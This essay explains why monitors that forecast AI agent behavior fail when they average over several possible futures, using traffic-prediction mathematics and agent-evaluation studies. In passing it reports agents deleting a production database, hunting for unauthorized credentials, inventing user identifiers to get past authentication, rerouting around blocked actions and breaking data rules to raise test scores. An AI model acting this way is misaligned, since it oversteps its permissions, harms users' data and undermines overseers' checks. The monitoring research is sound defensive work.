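# Why averaging over multimodal futures misleads monitors of AI agent behavior

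## Forecasting what an agent will do

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, reserves the term for systems that perceive their environment, reason about it more or less on their own, and act toward goals a user has set. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) emphasizes repetition. An agent gathers context, acts and observes the outcome in a loop, whereas a one-off prompt to a chatbot ends with the answer. Self-driving cars and household robots fit these descriptions, as do programs that let a large language model (a neural network that continues text) run commands, edit files and send email. Each such action by the model is called a tool call.

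Researchers who forecast traffic use the word "agent" more widely. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as any road user that makes its own decisions, such as a pedestrian, motorist or cyclist. The forecasting problem is much the same in both uses, because an observer sees the start of an agent's behavior and tries to predict the rest.

What the observer sees is a trajectory, the sequence of states or actions that the agent passes through. On a road, this is a list of positions, one for each moment. For a software agent, Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, write it as a chain of states $v$ and actions $a$:

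$$\tau = \langle v_0 \xrightarrow{a_1} v_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} \dots \rangle$$

Each action changes the state of the agent and its environment. The choice of action depends on everything that came before but is also partly random, so the same first few steps can have several continuations.

A car that slows as it approaches a junction, with its wheels still straight, may go straight on or turn, and its motion so far doesn't show which. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same example, a slowing car that could turn left or right, to explain why vehicles are hard to predict even though inertia and traffic rules limit their options.

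When a server returns a permission error halfway through a routine job, a software agent may ask its user for access, stop and report the failure, or work around the block by looking for another password or deleting whatever is in the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an attempted workaround from the company's internal incident log. A coding agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began to search configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens.

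In April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task for PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into mismatched credentials and "fixed" the problem by deleting a storage volume at the firm's cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took one call and nine seconds, and the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage that followed at 30 hours. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. A model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence of what caused its behavior, but this one seems about right as a list of what else the agent could have done.

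### Reactive and predictive monitors

People who use an agent often face a choice between approving every step and reading the result at the end. Approving every step wears people down. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts and that over time they stop looking closely. A middle option is a monitor, a second system that watches the agent while it runs and can raise an alarm, block an action or call in a person.

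A reactive monitor raises an alarm only when the agent is breaking a rule or has already broken one, while a predictive monitor responds to what the agent is likely to do next. Wang and Wei illustrate the difference with a car. A reactive monitor enforcing a rule against collisions can do little once a collision is unavoidable. A predictive monitor could raise an alarm earlier, while the car is accelerating toward a busy intersection and still has room to brake.

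Forecasting matters for agents because they take actions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that misinforms its user by inventing a fact with an agent that acts on the invented fact and deletes the wrong file. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces past incidents to tools with irreversible effects, such as those for sending email, executing code and modifying databases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that an agent's failure could cause harm directly, with no opportunity for a person to step in.

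A monitor may not have to forecast. It could inspect each action just before the action runs, and a good enough inspector would have stopped the PocketOS deletion without a forecast. Anthropic built a gate of this kind, in which a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, and blocks the command if the user did not authorize it. The full system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. When the danger lies in one recognizable command, a better gate may well be more useful than a forecast.

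Some harms involve no such command. Wang and Wei imagine a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a package from the porch, under a rule that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Lighting the stove and walking to the porch are both allowed, and the robot breaks the rule only by staying away too long. A reactive monitor would raise an alarm at minute ten, when the robot may still be outside carrying the package. To get the robot back in time, a monitor has to predict at minute five or six that it is unlikely to return before the limit.

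Blocking an unsafe action can also lead an agent to try a different one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports tests in which safeguards intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after the direct one was blocked. Here the monitor's refusal is the obstacle, as the permission error was in the earlier example. A monitor that judges one action at a time doesn't estimate what the agent will do after a refusal.

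A monitor's position in the agent's loop limits what it can prevent. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a guard that reads the updated record of the interaction before the language model's next turn. On AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, the guard cut the success rate of targeted attacks, excluding denial-of-service attacks, from 20.82% to 0.40%. But it cannot undo a tool call that has already returned its result, so to prevent a nine-second deletion it has to intervene at least one turn ahead.

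How far ahead a forecast can warn of a violation depends on the setting. In driving scenarios, Wang and Wei got warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at an alarm threshold that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. But the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that runtime monitors, including ProbGuard, offer guarantees over only one step or a short horizon.

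### Modes, and two ways to lose them

A mode is one distinct kind of future behavior, such as going straight, turning right, asking for access or deleting a file. Statistically, it is a cluster in the distribution of possible futures. Futures within a cluster differ in small ways, such as how wide a car takes a turn or how an agent words its request. The agent seldom or never behaves in ways that fall between clusters. A future is multimodal when its distribution has more than one mode. The word is better known for describing AI models that handle images or sound as well as text. Huang and colleagues distinguish that unrelated meaning from the one used here, which can apply even to the future of a model that reads only text.

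How to divide possible futures into modes is partly a matter of choice. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) points out that traffic research has no unified definition of a mode. Some researchers sort futures by the lane or place a car is heading for, others by what the car does (brake, accelerate, change lane), and others by how two cars settle who goes first. The choice matters because two forecasts can be about equally far from the true positions, on average, while only one correctly predicts which car yields.

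For the software agent, it makes sense to group possible futures by their consequences. Searching configuration files for a token and searching environment variables for one take different commands, but both end with the agent holding a credential that nobody gave it, so a monitor can treat them as one mode. Asking for access belongs in a separate mode, even if the agent's next command, such as listing the current folder, would be the same in both.

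A unimodal predictor outputs one future, or one future with a spread around it. Mozaffari and colleagues describe two ways to build one for vehicles. The first predicts positions directly, without representing maneuvers, so it can blend several maneuvers into one path. The second picks the most likely maneuver from a fixed list and predicts a path for that maneuver alone. It seldom produces a blend, but it leaves out every other maneuver and predicts poorly when the driver does something not on the list.

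The direct method is prone to mode-averaging, which means predicting a point between modes, where the agent seldom or never goes. Suppose nine in ten cars go straight at a junction and the tenth turns right, ending up 20 meters to the side. The average end point is 2 meters to the right of the straight path, where none of the cars goes. This forecast looks like a car drifting slightly in its lane, so it gives little warning that a car may cross the bicycle path. If the cars split evenly, the average is 10 meters to the right, on the corner. Predictors produce these averages because predicting the mean minimizes squared error, a very common training target. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a case with worse consequences, in which a car closing in on a slower one may safely brake or change lanes, but the average of the two maneuvers runs into the car in front.

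Adding a spread to the prediction is of limited help. A single bell curve wide enough to cover both the straight path and the turn still peaks between them, so the prediction becomes vague and is still wrong about the most likely place.

The obvious remedy is a predictor that outputs several futures, but such predictors can suffer from mode collapse, in which the futures come out nearly the same or the rarer ones are missing. A predictor with six outputs might produce six slightly different ways of going straight. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the data. Turning and going straight may both be valid futures for the same scene, but each recorded scene contains only the one that happened, so the predictor is never trained on both.

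The literature uses "mode collapse" loosely. Hugenholtz and colleagues apply it both to a model that outputs only the likeliest mode and to one that merges two distant modes into a single infeasible one. Mode-averaging, as used above, refers to the second. The distinction matters because the two errors differ in how easily they can be detected. An averaged path may cross a curb or a parked car, so a check against the map can expose it. A collapsed forecast shows an ordinary car going straight, with no sign that other possible paths were left out.

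### When there is nothing to average

Averaging requires quantities that can be added and divided, such as positions, speeds and the joint angles of a robot arm. Tool calls cannot be averaged, because no command lies halfway between "ask the user for access" and "delete the volume." In driving research, Mozaffari and colleagues make a similar distinction between predictors that output positions and predictors that output a class of maneuver, such as whether a car at a T-junction will leave to the east, west or south. A class predictor assigns a probability to each option instead of averaging them. Its output is less detailed, however, because "east" does not specify how wide the car will swing.

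A forecaster that describes an agent's next steps in text does not literally average modes, but it can still omit some, for example by describing only the typical future. If an agent with a permission error asks for access nineteen times in twenty, then "the agent will ask for access" is an excellent forecast by most measures of accuracy. But it omits the one time in twenty when the agent does something else, which is the case the monitor is meant to catch.

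The other way is to pool all the futures into one score. Pooling starts from a harm function, a rule that assigns each complete future a harm score, or simply a yes or no for whether it breaks a stated safety rule. Write $h(\tau)$ for that value and $p(\tau \mid s)$ for the probability of future $\tau$ from the current state $s$. The pooled score is then

$$\sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s)\, h(\tau).$$

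If the harm function assigns 1 to futures that break the rule and 0 to all others, the sum is the violation probability, meaning the total probability of the futures that break the rule. Wang and Wei compute its complement, the probability that the run will stay safe. Their monitor calculates this from how often one simplified state follows another in recorded runs (with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 cases) and intervenes when the probability drops below a threshold. The score is meaningful, but it doesn't indicate which violation is coming, or therefore whether to call the robot back to the kitchen or switch the stove off remotely.

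When harm is scored on a scale, the average over possible futures can be misleading. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of either asking or stopping, which both score 0, and a 2% chance of deleting the database, which scores 100. Its average score is 2, the same as that of an agent that is certain to leave behind some trivial clutter with a harm score of 2. A monitor that uses only the average can't distinguish the first agent, which needs very close watching, from the second, which only needs cleaning up after.

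When an agent's possible futures diverge, a monitor could keep a few representative futures with a weight on each, only the total probability of the bad ones, or only the worst future it considers plausible. Traffic research has mostly worked on the first option, to help a planner steer a car, and a monitor's needs are somewhat different. Zhou and colleagues, for example, do not require the confidence scores on their predicted paths to add up to one, because a ranking is enough for planning. A monitor that must raise an alarm at a 2% risk of deletion needs an accurate probability, and the deletion must be among the futures it kept.

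## Why the average of several futures misleads

A predictor learns using a loss function, which scores each forecast against what happened next. Training adjusts the predictor to minimize its average loss over the recorded cases. If several futures are possible and the predictor can output only one forecast, the loss function determines which forecast it outputs.

A car is approaching an obstacle in the middle of a wide lane. Half of drivers pass 1.5 meters to the left and half 1.5 meters to the right, and nothing in the approach shows which side a driver will take. The car's sideways position relative to the obstacle, $y$, ends up at −1.5 or +1.5 and never near 0.

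### Squared error and the mean

Under squared error, a forecast $x$ costs $(x-y)^2$. Let $m$ be the conditional mean, which is the average of $y$ over all cases that look the same up to the moment of the forecast. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, a report on neural networks that output whole distributions, finds the best forecast by adding and subtracting $m$ inside the square:

$$E[(x-y)^2] = (x-m)^2 + 2(x-m)\,E[m-y] + E[(m-y)^2]$$

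The middle term is zero, because $m$ is the average of $y$. The last term is the variance of $y$, which doesn't depend on the forecast. That leaves $(x-m)^2$, which is smallest when $x = m$.

At the obstacle, the mean is 0. This forecast is 1.5 meters off every time, so its squared error is always 2.25. A forecast of "left" is exactly right half the time and 3 meters off the other half, so its squared error averages 4.5. The mean therefore has half the error of "left", even though it predicts a collision that never happens and half of the drivers do go left.

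A bigger network does not help, because the mean is the optimum and a better network only gets closer to it. Bishop demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. An ordinary network learned from 1,000 examples to output joint angles for a given hand position. Averaging an elbow-up and an elbow-down solution always gives a straight elbow, so where both were possible, the hand ended at the edge of the arm's reach. The typical error was 0.0578 on an arm of length 1, compared with 0.0053 for a network that represented the two solutions separately. Ordinary networks of six different sizes all performed about equally badly.

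The variance left over at the optimum has two parts, as *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) sets out for robots that learn from demonstrations. One part is the variation within each mode and the other is the distance between modes. If drivers vary around each path with a standard deviation of 0.2 meters, the first part is 0.04 and the second is 2.25. Nearly all of the error then comes from the gap between left and right, which no single forecast can remove. (The paper calls this result mode collapse. In the terms used here it is mode-averaging.)

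The derivation applies to anything a network predicts as a list of numbers. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) examines world models, which predict the state that follows an action. The models in the paper predict a learned numerical representation of the future instead of positions. Under squared error, they output the mean of the representations, which may not correspond to any possible future. A monitor for software agents could have the same problem. It cannot average two tool calls directly, but if it encodes each call as a vector and is trained on squared error, it will average the vectors for "ask the user" and "delete the volume," and the result could be closest to the vector for some third command.

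### Absolute error and the median

Absolute error, $|x-y|$, leads to a different forecast. Suppose the forecast moves a small step to the right. It gets one step farther from every outcome on its left and one step closer to every outcome on its right, so the average error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}E|x-y| = P(y<x) - P(y>x).$$

Moving the forecast to the right reduces its average absolute error as long as more than half of the outcomes lie to its right. The best forecast by this measure is therefore the median, which has half of the outcomes on each side.

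At the obstacle, every point from −1.5 to +1.5 is a median with an average error of 1.5 meters, so absolute error neither favors the collision nor rules it out. This may be why Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, still saw averaging with a loss based on unsquared distance. In their example, a car nears an intersection and is slightly more likely to turn right than to go straight. A predictor limited to one path roughly predicts the mean of the two. Because the odds are nearly even, the loss barely changes along the line between the two modes.

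When the split is lopsided, the median can miss the minority mode entirely, while the mean shifts at least slightly toward it. Suppose that a car stays in the middle of its lane in 90% of cases and swerves 4 meters to the right, into a bicycle lane, in the other 10%. The mean is 0.4 meters to the right, but the median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the swerve were 40 meters or happened in 49% of cases.

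The median can also fall outside the most likely mode. If 40% of drivers pass the obstacle on the left, 40% pass on the right and 20% stop in front of it, the median is a car that stops.

The mean and the median are both valid forecasts, but squared error favors the mean and absolute error favors the median, so the choice of error measure can change which predictor ranks higher. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the true mean for each day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The first forecaster was clearly better by squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist was slightly better by absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The asset's value was usually well below its mean and occasionally far above it, and absolute error gives those rare large values less weight than squared error does.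 Ranking agent monitors by absolute error could likewise favor one that ignores rare events.

### Fitting a single bell curve

An obvious improvement is to predict a spread along with the center. The usual method is to fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the center $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, this amounts to minimizing

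$$E\left[\log\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

For any value of $\sigma$, only the squared error part of the loss depends on $\mu$, so the best center is again the mean, $m$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero then gives $\sigma^2 = E[(y-m)^2]$, the variance. Because the variance includes the distance between modes, the fitted curve is much wider than any single mode.

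A Gaussian fit uses only the mean and variance, so, as Bishop points out, it cannot distinguish a true Gaussian from any other distribution that shares those values. Drivers who split evenly around the obstacle therefore get the same curve as drivers who aim straight at it with a wide scatter.

The fitted curve produces a false alarm at the obstacle. It has a standard deviation of 1.5 meters and peaks at 0, where the obstacle is, so the obstacle is the car's most likely position under the curve. About 26% of the curve's probability lies within 0.5 meters of the obstacle, a third of a standard deviation on each side, although the true probability there is 0. A monitor that raises an alarm at a 5% risk of collision would go off for every car.

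The same monitor fails to raise an alarm for the swerving car. The car's mean is 0.4 meters, and its variance is $0.9 \times 0.4^2 + 0.1 \times 3.6^2 = 1.44$, for a standard deviation of 1.2 meters. If the bicycle lane begins 3 meters to the right, its edge is 2.6 meters from the mean, or about 2.17 standard deviations. The fitted curve puts about 1.5% of its probability beyond that edge, which is below the monitor's 5% threshold, but the true probability is 10%.

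The fitted curve's error depends on the rule's distance threshold. With a threshold of 1 meter, the curve gives a risk of 31%, about three times the true 10%. At 2 meters it gives 9%, which is nearly right only by luck. A test using the 2-meter threshold would make this predictor look well calibrated.

The underestimate gets far worse when swerves are rarer. If only 1% of cars swerve, the mean moves to 0.04 meters and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.4. The curve then gives a probability of less than one in a trillion for positions beyond 3 meters. Real drivers also vary within their lane, which would widen the curve somewhat, but the estimate would still be many orders of magnitude too low. Dangerous actions by software agents are often similarly rare.

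Huang measured the error from predicting a single curve in a simulation with two branches 2.5 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.12. The error measure was energy distance, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the true one. A predictor that gave one point scored 0.87, and one that gave a single Gaussian scored 0.19. A predictor of almost the same size as the Gaussian one, but which used two Gaussians, scored 0.002. Predicting a spread instead of a point reduced the error, but most of the remaining error disappeared only when the predictor could represent both branches.

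### Spreading over modes or picking one

Maximum likelihood stretches the curve over both modes because of how it treats omissions. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence makes this visible. It measures how far a predicted distribution $q$ is from the true distribution $p$, and its value depends on the order in which the two appear:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

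The first, or forward, direction averages over what happens. If $q$ gives zero probability to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite, so the best $q$ covers every mode, even if that means also covering the empty space between them. Maximum likelihood minimizes the divergence in this direction, because the term that involves only $p$ is fixed.

The reverse divergence averages over the predictor's outputs. It is infinite if $q$ puts probability where $p$ has none, but leaving out a real mode adds little to it. If a predictor matches one mode perfectly and drops another of weight $w$, its reverse divergence is $-\log(1-w)$. This shrinks as the missing mode gets rarer, from 0.69 when the modes are equally likely to 0.105 when the missing mode has a 10% chance and 0.01 when it has a 1% chance.

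*Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) shows both effects by fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of two. The forward direction reproduces the mixture's overall mean and variance. If the modes are far enough apart, the reverse direction fits only one of them, generally the one with the most total probability. Minka considers neither direction better in general, because the choice depends on what the approximation needs to preserve.

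Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, prefer reverse divergence for robots that learn by copying an expert. If the expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, a learner that minimizes forward divergence and can output only one bell curve steers into the tree. A learner that minimizes reverse divergence picks one side and passes safely. This works for a robot choosing its own path, because it needs only one good path. But a monitor has to predict a path it doesn't choose. If experts go left and right equally often, a monitor that always forecasts "left" is wrong half the time.

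A smaller experiment by Ke and colleagues uses discrete actions, so there are no positions to average. An expert chooses action a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner can always choose a, always choose b, or follow a fixed random mix of all three. A learner that minimizes forward divergence follows the mix, because only the mix gives both a and b some probability, even though it also gives some to c. A predictor with too few options can therefore put probability on behavior that never occurs, even when the actions are discrete, as tool calls are.

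A predictor flexible enough to match $p$ exactly can bring both divergences to zero, so the choice between them matters much less. Language models come closer to an exact match than a single bell curve does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on text minimizes forward divergence, so a model has to give some probability to every sequence in its training data. Later training can have the opposite effect. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), the common reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models, which reward correct answers, minimize reverse divergence and tend to concentrate a model on a single solution.

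For a monitor, it matters which model this happens to. If the agent has concentrated on one way of working, a forecast with one mode is accurate. But if a separate forecasting model went through such training, its forecasts may leave out things the agent still does.

### The order of operations

A monitor can also go wrong after the prediction, even with a perfect predictor. Suppose it has the full distribution of futures $\tau$ and a harm function $h$. It could average the futures and score the result, or score each future and average the scores. In general these differ:

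$$h(E[\tau]) \neq E[h(\tau)].$$

At the obstacle, let $h$ be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The average future is a collision, so its harm is 1, but the average harm over the two real futures is 0. For the swerving car, let $h$ be 1 beyond 3 meters and 0 otherwise. The average future, at 0.4 meters, has a harm of 0, but the average harm is 0.1. Huang makes the same point about planning, where one trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses the model's mean or its whole distribution.

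When the harm function curves in only one direction, Jensen's inequality determines which is larger, the harm of the average future or the average harm. For a convex function, which curves upward, $h(E[\tau]) \le E[h(\tau)]$. If harm equals the square of the swerve, the average future has a harm of 0.16, while the average harm is 1.6, ten times as much, and the difference of 1.44 is the variance of the swerve.

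Harm that levels off has the opposite effect. Suppose that restoring a database takes an hour whether an agent has deleted 100 records or 1,000, and that the agent deletes 1,000 records in 10% of runs and none in the rest. In the average future, the agent deletes 100 records and restoring them takes an hour, but the average restoration time across runs is six minutes.

A yes-or-no safety rule is a step function, which is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality does not determine in general whether applying the rule to the average future overstates or understates the risk. That is why averaging could produce a false alarm at the obstacle and a missed alarm in the bicycle lane.

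The violation probability is also an average, but a legitimate one, because the scoring comes first. Huang writes it as a sum over modes, with each mode's probability multiplied by the chance of failure within that mode:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_k \pi_k\, P(\text{violation} \mid \text{mode } k).$$

A swerve that has a 10% chance of happening and always ends in the bicycle lane adds its full 10% to this sum, no matter how little it moves the mean position.

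Squared error is the right loss here because, as Gneiting notes, the probability of an event equals the average of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. A predictor trained with squared error on records of whether each run broke the rule learns the violation probability. For the swerving car it outputs 0.1, whereas training on positions with the same loss gave the useless prediction of 0.4 meters. Absolute error fails on these records because it trains the predictor to output the median, which is 0 whenever the violation probability is below one half. A monitor trained that way would report no risk until a violation became more likely than not.

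### Three separate errors

The error in both driving examples is averaging the states. A 10% chance of a 4-meter swerve and a constant drift of 0.4 meters produce the same forecast, so no later step can recover the difference.

Pooling harm scores, as with the agent that had a 2% chance of deleting a database, correctly scores each future before averaging. The average harm of 2 is a correct expected harm, and may be exactly what someone needs to weigh the expected loss against the drawbacks of an interruption. Giving a separate probability for each level of severity keeps the rare deletion visible and distinguishes this agent from one that always leaves trivial clutter.

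A monitor could also average only the worst futures. Over the worst 5%, the agent that may delete the database has an average harm of 40, while the one that leaves clutter still has 2. But such tail averages are hard to check. Gneiting proved that no scoring function makes a tail average, on its own, the best forecast, so no score can train and test a forecast of the tail average alone the way squared error does for the mean.

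Reporting only the most likely future involves no averaging. It is the best strategy under a score that counts every forecast that comes close enough as right and all others as equally wrong. For the swerving car, that forecast is "stays in its lane," which leaves out the violation.

Over many steps, this error can hide a violation that is more likely than not. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, with an independent 5% chance of overstepping its permissions at each one. The single most likely run contains no violation, because the safe choice is more likely at every step. But that run has a probability of only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. In the other 64% of runs, the agent oversteps at least once.

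### When an average is good enough

For a smooth harm function and a fairly narrow spread, the gap between the two orders of operation is roughly

$$E[h(y)] - h(m) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h''(m)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $h''$ measures how sharply the harm function curves. The gap is small when either the curvature or the variance is small.

If harm is linear across the whole range of outcomes, the harm of the average outcome equals the average harm, even when there are several modes. Suppose an agent uses 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in 90% of runs and 200,000 in the rest, at a fixed price per token. It uses 29,000 tokens on average, and the price of 29,000 tokens is exactly its average cost, although no run uses that amount. But if the agent has a hard budget of 100,000 tokens, harm jumps at that limit, and the average doesn't show that one run in ten exceeds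 it.

With only one mode, the mean is usually a place where the agent really goes, and a bell curve may describe the spread well. Even then, the mean is enough by itself only when the safety limit is many standard deviations away. A car that passes a curb with an average clearance of 0.4 meters and a standard deviation of 0.3 meters looks safe on average, but if the spread is Gaussian, it hits the curb about 9% of the time, as the fitted curve correctly predicts.

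The same predictor can be sound in one situation and misleading in another. Bishop generated 1,000 points along a wavy curve on which each value of $t$ gives one value of $x$, apart from a little noise. A network trained with squared error to predict $x$ from $t$ followed the curve closely. A network trained on the same points to predict $t$ from $x$ fit poorly over part of the range. Near $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.8$, the curve has a single branch and the average is a reasonable answer, but at $x = 0.5$ it has three branches.

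## Testing whether an agent's futures really diverge

To find out whether an agent's futures split from a point halfway through a job, someone has to run it many times from that point and compare how the runs end. No plot shows this directly, the way a plot of Bishop's curve shows where one branch becomes three.

### The procedure

The test starts from a frozen state, a saved copy of everything that could affect what the agent does next. For a software agent, this means the files, databases, open pages and the conversation so far, because the model reads the conversation before every step. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate business software through a browser. Before each run, they restored every application to the same initial state, with software versions and starting data locked.

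The model itself is harder to hold constant when another company hosts it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed their coding agent versions and model names, but the build, load or routing behind a name could still change. The differences they measured between runs include the effects of any such changes.

The agent then runs many times with the settings it will have in real use. The temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, but runs can differ even when it is set to zero. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per setting on 500 software issues, for 60,000 runs in all. At temperature zero, one agent resolved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues,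 depending on the run.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, and evaluators need to remove them before counting clusters because a fault can look like a separate mode of the agent's behavior. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, drop runs in which the account ran out of credit, the isolated computer stopped working or the agent made no tool calls. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, traced most failures of the model at the bottom of their coding-agent ranking to the hosting service, which mishandled its tool-call arguments.

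Each remaining run gets a label for its consequence. After a permission error, the labels might be "asked for access," "stopped and reported," "took another credential" and "deleted something." When nobody knows the modes in advance, measuring the distance between runs can help identify them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two distances. The first compares how often each action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two runs' action frequencies from their midpoint. The second compares the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one.

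Neither distance measures harm. Suppose a normal run reads a file, edits it and runs the tests. A second run does the tests first, then reads and edits. A third reads and edits, then deletes the database instead of running the tests. When we compare the order of actions, the harmless reshuffle is 2/3 away from the normal run and the deletion is only 1/3 away. Comparing the mix of actions works better here, giving 0 for the reshuffle and 1/3 for the deletion. But in runs of 100 actions, replacing one test with a deletion changes the mix distance by 0.01 or less. Dangerous actions therefore need their own labels before clustering starts.

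Clustering software can also discard the runs that matter most. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses HDBSCAN to group the actions and observations from repeated runs into shared states, and reports that successful and failed runs moved apart as their histories grew. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and marks isolated points as noise. A monitor's designer should check those points too, since a deletion that occurs in only one run out of 50 may well be among them.

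The last part of the procedure is to repeat the earlier parts from later states. Suppose 100 runs from the permission error produce 60 requests for access, 30 failure reports and 10 searches for another credential. If another 100 runs start one step later, after the agent has written that it will look for another way in, and 90 of them search for a credential, then the futures diverged between those two states.

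In symbols, let $V_k(h_t)$ be the probability of ending in mode $k$ given the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. Then

$$V_k(h_t) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid h_t)\, V_k(h_t, a),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next steps, including the environment's reply. The 10% chance of a search is thus an average of a 90% chance after one sentence and a chance near zero after the others. A fork is a step at which these probabilities differ widely. Small samples can produce false forks, because with 20 restarts and a true probability of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

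### What a mean and standard deviation leave out

If half of an agent's runs score 0.21 and half score 0.79, the scores have the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (about 0.29) as scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Listing or plotting the score from every run shows the difference between these cases, but the mean and standard deviation do not.

In one SaaS-Bench task, which involves processing an expense claim across three applications, Shi and colleagues ran three of the models they tested three times each. Every run scored either 0.10 or at least 0.70. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Three runs are too few to say how often a model fails, but they are enough to show that Qwen's average of 0.53 and Gemini's average of 0.30 are not close to the score of any run.

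A rare cluster is even easier to lose. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. Three agents were each paired with two models, and each pairing was run 52 times, for 312 runs in all. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked, so the much larger differences between runs came from what the agents (or the model service) did.

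Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained the program on a file meant only for evaluation, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score one by one. The seven highest scores in the study all came from these runs. Excluding the ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changes the spread between the six pairings' means, which falls from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

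The pairing with the most violations shows why the means are so uninformative. Five of its 52 runs broke a rule. These runs averaged about 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the rest, but they raised the pairing's mean by only 0.0048, less than half the standard deviation of its compliant runs. Across the pairings, the median standard deviation was 0.0133 with the violations and 0.0107 without them. The difference is visible, but a slightly noisier agent that follows every rule could also have a standard deviation of 0.0133.

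Even plotting the scores would not have revealed every violation. All five runs that trained on the evaluation file scored above every compliant run. The other five violating runs scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036, and three of them scored no higher than compliant runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing data through every delivered program and reading each suspicious case. They also checked a simpler screen, which flags a run whose evaluation score is much higher than its score on the hidden flights. It would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that trained on the evaluation file.

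The high scores may be real improvements, since the forbidden file contained extra flights from the same year as the hidden ones. Even so, someone who runs an agent several times and keeps the best score is more likely to pick a run that broke the rules than someone who picks a run at random.

### How often outcomes split

Podivilov and colleagues ran one configuration five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the formal checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 were flaky, passing in some runs and failing in others. The overall quality index still varied little, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, because a new failure in one scenario tends to offset a new pass in another. They deliberately chose a mid-range model to expose variation, so the flaky share would probably be lower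 with a stronger model.

Sediqin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 professional tasks five times each, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. Scores were steady on most tasks but varied widely on a minority. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.350 for tasks that moved between the pass, partial and fail bands. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. A single figure for the agent's variability would describe neither the steady tasks nor the unstable ones.

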